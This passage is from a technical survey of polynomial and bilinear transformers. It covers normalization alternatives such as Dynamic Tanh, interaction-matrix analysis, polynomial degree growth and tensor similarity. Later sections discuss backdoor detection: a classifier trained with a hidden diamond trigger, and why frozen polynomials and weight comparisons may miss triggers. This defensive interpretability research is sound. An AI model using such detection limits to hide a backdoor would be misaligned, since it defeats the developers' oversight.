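DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a learned scalar, and γ and β are a learned gain and bias, as in LayerNorm. The tanh acts on each entry separately, so the layer doesn't need to compute a mean or a norm.

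Zhu and colleagues chose tanh after plotting the inputs of trained LayerNorms against their outputs. For any one token, the plot is a straight line with a slope of 1 divided by the standard deviation of the token's entries. Tokens with extreme entries tend to have larger standard deviations and therefore flatter lines. Together, the lines from many tokens form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the points lie in its nearly linear middle, and the rest are extreme values that LayerNorm shrinks.

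"Transformers without Normalization" reports results for LLaMA models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. At every size, the loss with Dynamic Tanh was within 0.01 of the loss with RMSNorm, and the average scores on 15 benchmarks were identical. These models have SwiGLU layers, but the results do not answer Riggs's objection, because tanh still limits the size of every layer's input.

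Dynamic Tanh makes the algebra worse than RMSNorm does in one important respect, because it scales each entry of a vector by a different factor. With α = 0.5, it turns (3, 4) into (0.91, 0.96), which raises the ratio of the first entry to the second from 0.75 to 0.94. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by one number, so without the gain it preserves the vector's direction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) relies on this to rank the connections into a layer by their weights, since a common factor can't change the ranking. Freezing a Dynamic Tanh layer with 2,048 entries requires recording 2,048 factors per token, compared with one for RMSNorm.

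Unlike normalization, Dynamic Tanh acts on each entry separately, so a change to one entry does not affect the others. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for how sparsely features interact, uses it for this reason. The researchers needed the Jacobian of the feed-forward block, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, and an element-wise function makes it practical to compute. But those slopes depend on the input, so they cannot be computed from the weights alone.

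Later designs change the curve but still act on each element separately. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm with a simplification, and proposes DyISRU, which treats outliers more like normalization does. DyISRU is based on the inverse square root unit, x/√(c + x²). RMSNorm acts on one entry in the same way, up to a constant factor, when the other entries are fixed.

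Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched many curves in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* and chose Derf, which applies the error function to αx + s, where s is a learned shift. ViT-Base, a standard image transformer, reached 82.8% accuracy with Derf, 82.5% with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% with LayerNorm.

ViT-Base did not train when a plain linear function replaced normalization, but it reached 82.0% to 82.2% accuracy when the same function was clipped to keep its output within fixed limits. Among the unbounded functions tested, the fastest-growing one that still worked grew only logarithmically, and even x^(2/3) failed. Every nonconstant polynomial in one variable grows at least as fast as a linear function, so these results suggest that no polynomial could replace normalization in this setup. The results come from one architecture with standard training settings, and the small bilinear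 models show that shallower networks can train without a bounded function.

### Which methods leave a linear model

For exact analysis, what matters is the operation that remains after training.

| Method | Operation that remains | Largest model described here |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization from the start | none | one-layer language model, 22 million parameters |
| Batch-averaged scale | multiplication by a constant | four-layer image classifier |
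| Removal by fine-tuning | multiplication by a constant | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Scale of the first token only | one division per text | two-layer language model, 2.9 million parameters |
| Dynamic Tanh | tanh of every entry | LLaMA, 70 billion parameters |
| Derf and DyISRU | another S-shaped function of every entry | ViT-Base for Derf |

The first three methods leave a linear step that folds into the weights. The first-token scale is nearly as convenient, since it only rescales the logits. The methods in the last two rows leave a model no closer to being a polynomial than one with RMSNorm.

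The experiments with ViT-Base and GPT-2 suggest that a deep model may need a nonlinearity to control its activations early in training but can learn to work without it later. A bilinear transformer could therefore train with RMSNorm and phase it out near the end, as Kanavalau and colleagues did with their small SwiGLU models. Dynamic Tanh might also fill this temporary role, since tanh(αx) is close to αx for most entries and could be gradually replaced by it during training. Chen and colleagues found that an equal mixture of a bounded curve and a linear function failed when training started from random weights, but they did not try introducing the linear part after the model had learned.

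## How much of the computation can be read from the weights

How much of a bilinear transformer researchers can analyze exactly depends on how they treat softmax and normalization. If they keep both in the model, they can analyze one feed-forward layer at a time. If they freeze both at their values for one text, the whole model becomes a polynomial, but its coefficients hold only for that text. A model built entirely from polynomials has the same coefficients for every text, but it has so many coefficients that researchers have understood only very small examples.

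### Single layers in models with softmax and normalization

Pearce and colleagues could compute an interaction matrix and its eigenvectors for any output direction of a feed-forward layer in their bilinear language models, which keep softmax attention and normalization. Choosing the direction is the hard part. The unembedding matrix of a one-layer image classifier supplies one direction for each class, but a middle layer of a language model writes to the residual stream, where the directions that matter depend on how later layers use them. If the model were polynomial, a researcher could trace these directions back from the logits through the weights, but softmax and normalization prevent this.

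Pearce and colleagues therefore took their directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. They trained the autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward layers, using about 150 million tokens of text and allowing 30 active features per token. If f and g are the directions of two input features, and Q is the interaction matrix for an output feature, then fᵀQg measures how strongly the two inputs act together on that output. This number can be computed directly from the model's weights once the input and output directions are chosen, but choosing them requires data.

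Pearce and colleagues also describe a method that needs no data. It uses a singular value decomposition of the layer's tensor to find the output directions with the largest coefficients. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the top direction separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from digits with a strong horizontal line, especially 5. They did not find these directions much easier to interpret than the digit classes themselves.

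### A negation circuit

The main language example comes from a 6-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never", and raises the logits of positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its interaction matrix has large positive entries between features that predict negative words and features for negation. Neither kind of input feature has much effect on its own. The layer therefore pushes the prediction toward a positive word when the model is about to predict a negative word and the current token is "not".

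The matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A pair of opposite signs is what one would expect from a product of two quantities. If s is the strength of the negative prediction and n the strength of the negation, then

sn = ¼(s + n)² − ¼(s − n)²

The two squares cancel when s = 1 and n = 0. When s = n = 1, the second square is zero and the result is 1. Pearce and colleagues predicted the feature's activation using only these two eigenvectors, with a correlation of 0.66 across all tokens and 0.76 across tokens where the feature was active.

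They say they cherry-picked this circuit, so their broader test matters more. They took a layer about two thirds of the way through each of three models, with 6, 12 and 16 layers, and approximated every output feature by its top eigenvectors. On tokens where the feature was active, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75.

This is a good result for such a simple approximation, but a correlation of 0.75 explains only 56% of the variance. The test also excludes tokens where the feature is inactive, and correlations are generally lower on those tokens.

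The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on one layer of the 16-layer model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the usual measure of autoencoder quality, the share of the model's loss that it recovers, rose only from 0.60 to 0.66. The language model's weights were the same in all five cases, so whether the layer looked simple depended mostly on the directions the researchers had learned from data.

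Normalization lets the eigenvalues bound a layer's output. Suppose an explanation of one output omits only eigenvalues between −0.01 and 0.01. With 512-dimensional inputs and the gain merged into the weights, the omitted part is at most 5.12 in absolute value for any text. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds could support safety guarantees. But each bound covers only one layer and does not show which texts produce a given input vector.

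### A whole-model polynomial for one text

With the attention patterns and normalization scales frozen, a model with L blocks is a polynomial in the token embeddings. Only the bilinear layers raise its degree, and each at most doubles it, so the degree is up to 2ᴸ, or 4,096 for 12 blocks. The residual connections add terms of lower degree, down to the linear path from the embedding to the logits.

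A small example shows how the coefficients depend on the recorded text. Suppose two tokens have the one-number embeddings x₁ and x₂, and a head at the second position gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. With the residual connection, the next layer receives 0.88x₁ + 1.12x₂. If that layer squares its input, its output is

0.77x₁² + 1.97x₁x₂ + 1.25x₂²

On another text, the same head might give the tokens attention weights of 0.12 and 0.88. The output would be 0.01x₁² + 0.45x₁x₂ + 3.53x₂². The interaction coefficient between the two tokens would fall from 1.97 to 0.45, although the model's learned weights would be the same.

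Frozen polynomials can't rule out a backdoor, because a polynomial recorded on clean text may not match the model's behavior on text that contains the trigger.

With squared attention scores, a researcher can freeze only the denominators, as Tongloy and colleagues did. When they tried this with a softmax transformer, the exponentials in the two blocks compounded, and the numbers usually became too large for the computer to represent. They could complete the calculation for only 4.5% of sentence pairs.

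### How fast the degree grows

In a transformer with bilinear attention, bilinear feed-forward layers and no per-token normalization, nothing needs to be frozen. Attention multiplies the polynomial degree by 5 and the feed-forward layer doubles it, so each block multiplies it by 10.

| Blocks | Highest degree, patterns and scales frozen | Highest degree, everything polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
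| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 million |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1 trillion |

The degree overstates how many different tokens a term can combine, because it also counts repeated copies of the same vector. In the first block, a term of degree 10 contains four copies of the current token's vector and three copies each of two source tokens' vectors, so it involves at most three tokens. With a vocabulary of 4,096, a table of all such triples would have 69 billion entries for each output and each pair of distances. After two blocks, a single term can combine up to 23 tokens, and the corresponding table would have about 10^83 entries.

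Trained models may also rely mainly on terms well below the highest degree. The model of Tongloy and colleagues has a maximum degree of 200, counting the squaring in its output layer. When they scaled all the words' strengths up from zero, the output rose roughly as a power between 30 and 45. That is far below 200, but still high enough that at half strength the output would be about a billionth of its full value or less.

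In the three-layer image classifier of Dooms and colleagues, the maximum degree is 2³ = 8, but about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices in the first two layers comes from products with the constant 1, which leave the degree unchanged. These layers are nearly linear, so most of the multiplication happens in the third.

### Working without the full tensor

The usual reply to concerns about degree is that nobody has to write out the full polynomial. The method of Dooms and colleagues works through the network one layer at a time, in three steps:

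1. Starting from the input, it rewrites each layer so that its output dimensions are orthonormal, and moves whatever is left over into the next layer.
2. Starting from the output, it calculates how much each hidden dimension contributes to the coefficients of the whole network.
3. It removes the dimensions that contribute least.

For L layers of width h, the time is proportional to L·h⁴ and the memory to h³. Increasing the width therefore raises both much faster than increasing the depth. At a width of 4,096, which is common in models with several billion parameters, h³ is about 69 billion numbers.

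In the three-layer classifier, Dooms and colleagues removed about 70% of the hidden dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. Treating the layers separately would have hidden this structure, because decomposing each layer's tensor alone gave effective dimensions between 83 and 229 at different points in the network, compared with 2 to 13 for the algorithm that decomposes the whole network. They then traced the main eigenvector for each digit back through the nearly linear layers to the pixels, which produced images that looked like typical digits. They found all of this from the weights, but the network has no attention and solves a much easier task than language modeling.

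Layer-by-layer algorithms can compute the full polynomial's overall size or its inner product with another polynomial, but they do not in general find the input with the largest output, which a search for a backdoor trigger requires. For a quadratic, the largest eigenvalue gives the maximum over all inputs of a fixed norm. For polynomials of degree 3 or more, finding this maximum is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

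### Tensor similarity

In May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced tensor similarity, which uses the layer-by-layer approach to compare two polynomial models. Like the cosine similarity of two vectors, it is the inner product of the models' weight tensors divided by the norm of each. If the tensors are fully symmetrized first, a similarity of 1 means the models compute the same function up to a positive factor.

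The inner product also has a meaning in terms of behavior. Let two quadratic outputs be xᵀPx and xᵀQx, with P and Q symmetric. If the entries of x are independent and follow a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, the expected product of the outputs is

E[(xᵀPx)(xᵀQx)] = 2 tr(PQ) + tr(P) tr(Q)

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The right side contains only weights, yet it gives the average agreement over all Gaussian inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive a similar formula for polynomials of any degree.

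For example, we can compare the polynomial x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂² from the first worked example with x₁x₂. The formula gives 4 for the two together, 24 for the first with itself and 1 for the second with itself. Their similarity is therefore 4/√24, or about 0.82.

For stacks of bilinear layers, the algorithm keeps a matrix G of inner products between the hidden dimensions of model 1 and those of model 2. It starts with the identity matrix and updates G at each layer:

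G ← D₁[(L₁GL₂ᵀ) ⊙ (R₁GR₂ᵀ) + (L₁GR₂ᵀ) ⊙ (R₁GL₂ᵀ)]D₂ᵀ

The brackets contain a second product because swapping L and R does not change a bilinear layer's output. After the last layer, the trace of G is the inner product of the two models.

This recursion only approximates the Gaussian average. It leaves out the term tr(P) tr(Q), so in the example it gives 0.89 instead of 0.82. For deeper stacks, it also symmetrizes each layer separately instead of the whole tensor. In their post about the paper, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call it "a very tight approximation".

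The approximation can give a similarity of 0 for two stacks that compute the same function. This happens when one squares x₁x₂ and the other multiplies x₁² by x₂², because their first layers have no terms in common and G is therefore zero after the first update. With the recursion, a score of 1 still proves that two models compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a low score does not prove that they differ. This is probably a minor problem for checkpoints from a single training run, which usually resemble each other layer by layer.

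### Detecting a backdoor

The clearest test used the house-number classifier with the black-diamond backdoor, a model with a single bilinear layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it normally, then continued training with the diamond on 10% of the images. They saved checkpoints before and after the backdoor appeared, and subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within each group. A larger difference means the similarity measure separates the groups more clearly.

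| What they compared | Information needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | ordinary test data | 0.09 |
| Raw weight matrices | weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | weights | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the class "9" only | weights and the target class | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity did not use the trigger, yet it showed the change much more clearly than outputs on clean images did. The result for class "9" is less impressive because it requires knowing which class the backdoor targets. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues admit in the post that choosing this class in advance would be cheating, but say one could find the affected classes by attributing the change to individual outputs.

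The method also needs a trusted earlier checkpoint, which a developer checking another company's model might not have. A difference of 0.24 shows only that the function changed, which ordinary training can also cause.

A related experiment shows that the measure can locate such ordinary changes. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues taught a classifier the digits 0 to 4, added the others one at a time, removed 9 from the training data and then put it back. The similarity for the class "9" grouped the checkpoints from before 9 was added with those from after it was removed, and separated both from those saved while 9 was in the training data. Raw-weight similarity showed this pattern much less clearly.

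### A two-layer language model

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied tensor similarity to their two-layer bilinear attention model, which they trained on the Pile. They compared 101 checkpoints, spaced more closely early in training. Tensor similarity divided training into several periods with sharp transitions between them. The other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

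The model's predictions of short token sequences kept changing through most of training, which is evidence that tensor similarity picked up real changes. But Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not investigate what changed at each transition. In the post, they say the method can show where two models differ but not what the difference is.

The similarity of the logits on random Gaussian inputs was one of the measures that apparently missed the transitions. This is surprising, because tensor similarity is supposed to equal the average agreement on such inputs. The approximation in the recursion could explain the discrepancy. So could sampling error, because the two-layer model is a polynomial of degree 25. For the simplest such polynomial, x²⁵, the average squared output depends mainly on inputs about seven standard deviations from zero. A normal variable is that extreme only a few times in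 a trillion, so an ordinary sample would miss those inputs. The problem is milder for a polynomial that spreads over many variables, as a language model's does.

### Do Gaussian inputs resemble text?

A language model never receives Gaussian inputs in normal use. At each position, the two-layer model receives one of 4,096 embedding vectors, and token order follows the patterns of language. Gaussian inputs, by contrast, can point in any direction and are independent from one position to the next.

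For example, x₁² and x₁² + 10x₁x₂ agree on every input with x₂ = 0, but the Gaussian formula gives them a similarity of only 0.17. This low score is uninformative about the model's behavior if x₂ is zero on all text, but it is a useful warning for a safety researcher if x₂ is the direction of a backdoor trigger.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used small networks that find the second-largest of four numbers to test how much the input distribution matters. They tried nine distributions, including uniform, correlated and mostly zero inputs. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10, because many weights then had no influence on the answer. Text may be closer to this exception, since most possible sequences of tokens never occur. Four-number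 inputs are far too simple to show what happens in a language model.

A commenter on the post raised the same concern, that random strings would account for a disproportionate share of the measured difference between two language models. The reply was that showing differences on random strings is an advantage, and that one could instead weight the inner product by the covariance of real data. This weighting would help, but the result would then depend on data. It would also capture only how pairs of input entries vary together, whereas the exact average product of two polynomials of degree 25 depends on averages of products of up to 50 entries.

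### Exact coefficients and understanding

Even a perfect method for computing with the coefficients would not explain what the model does. Riggs reported in 2026 that he had not yet been able to interpret a polynomial transformer the size of GPT-2 small, and that even language tasks and toy algorithmic tasks on such networks were very difficult to reverse-engineer. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* likewise finds that interpretability is one of the least developed uses of tensor methods, with only three substantive works.

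Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how closely it matches the model) from its complexity (how long a description a person needs). They propose finding the least complex explanation that is faithful enough for the purpose. A model's own polynomial is perfectly faithful, but it is longer than the original weights when written out. The description "a mathematical function" is short, but it doesn't explain anything about a component.

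*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) multiplies out the paths of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. It uses a transcoder for the feed-forward layer and keeps the attention patterns as functions of the input. This gives about 331 million explicit weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

Many of the largest weights were misleading. On the direct path from the token "IN", the largest weight raised the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. Such weights probably arise because the model represents thousands of tokens and features in a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so some connections appear as side effects of others. A polynomial transformer also has a narrow residual stream, so its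 exact coefficients probably contain many such side effects.

Although the weights were exact, the researchers still needed data to find the ones that mattered. They measured each weight's effect over about 537 million tokens of training text. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, but the helpful weights still appeared to outnumber the parameters in the original model, so what remained was not a short explanation.

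Exact attributions can also differ from the reasons people give. Tongloy and colleagues compared their model's exact word contributions with the words human annotators had marked as important. On average, 52% of the top-ranked words matched. A baseline that used no model and ranked the last words of each sentence pair highest scored 59%.

Some very small polynomial transformers can be read from their weights. *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, a project proposal, describes one trained on an artificial language with known rules. Multiplying the embedding and unembedding matrices shows which verbs tend to follow each name. For example, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. The language also has four rules in which an earlier word helps determine the next one, such as "beach", then "big" a few words later, then "at". Two of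 these rules are visible in a slice of the QK circuit. The other two have negative entries there, but the matching OV entries are also negative, so the resulting effects are positive. The researchers knew which rules to look for, which they would not know for ordinary text.

Scaling up this kind of reading requires simpler connections between layers as well as exact algebra. According to a reply in the comments on the tensor similarity post, Dooms's method for simplifying multilayer networks reduces the number of hidden dimensions but leaves them densely connected, which makes later features hard to explain in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the dimensions can reduce the connections somewhat, but the method requires orthogonal features, which limits sparsity.

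The table compares what a researcher can learn about a bilinear transformer with each treatment of softmax and normalization.

| | Softmax and normalization kept | Patterns and scales frozen | Everything polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Each bilinear layer, as a function of the vector it receives | The whole model on the recorded text, and its response to changes that leave the patterns and scales the same | The logits for every text, apart from any final normalization |
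| Depends on a given input | Attention patterns and normalization scales; the choice of features also depends on training data for the autoencoder | Every coefficient that involves an attention weight or a normalization scale | No coefficient |
| Lost | An exact account of how layers work together | How the model sets its patterns and scales, and what it does on other texts | Softmax and per-token normalization, at an unknown cost in large models; any description short enough to read |
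| Highest degree after 12 blocks | 2 within each feed-forward layer; the whole model is not a polynomial | 4,096 | 1 trillion |
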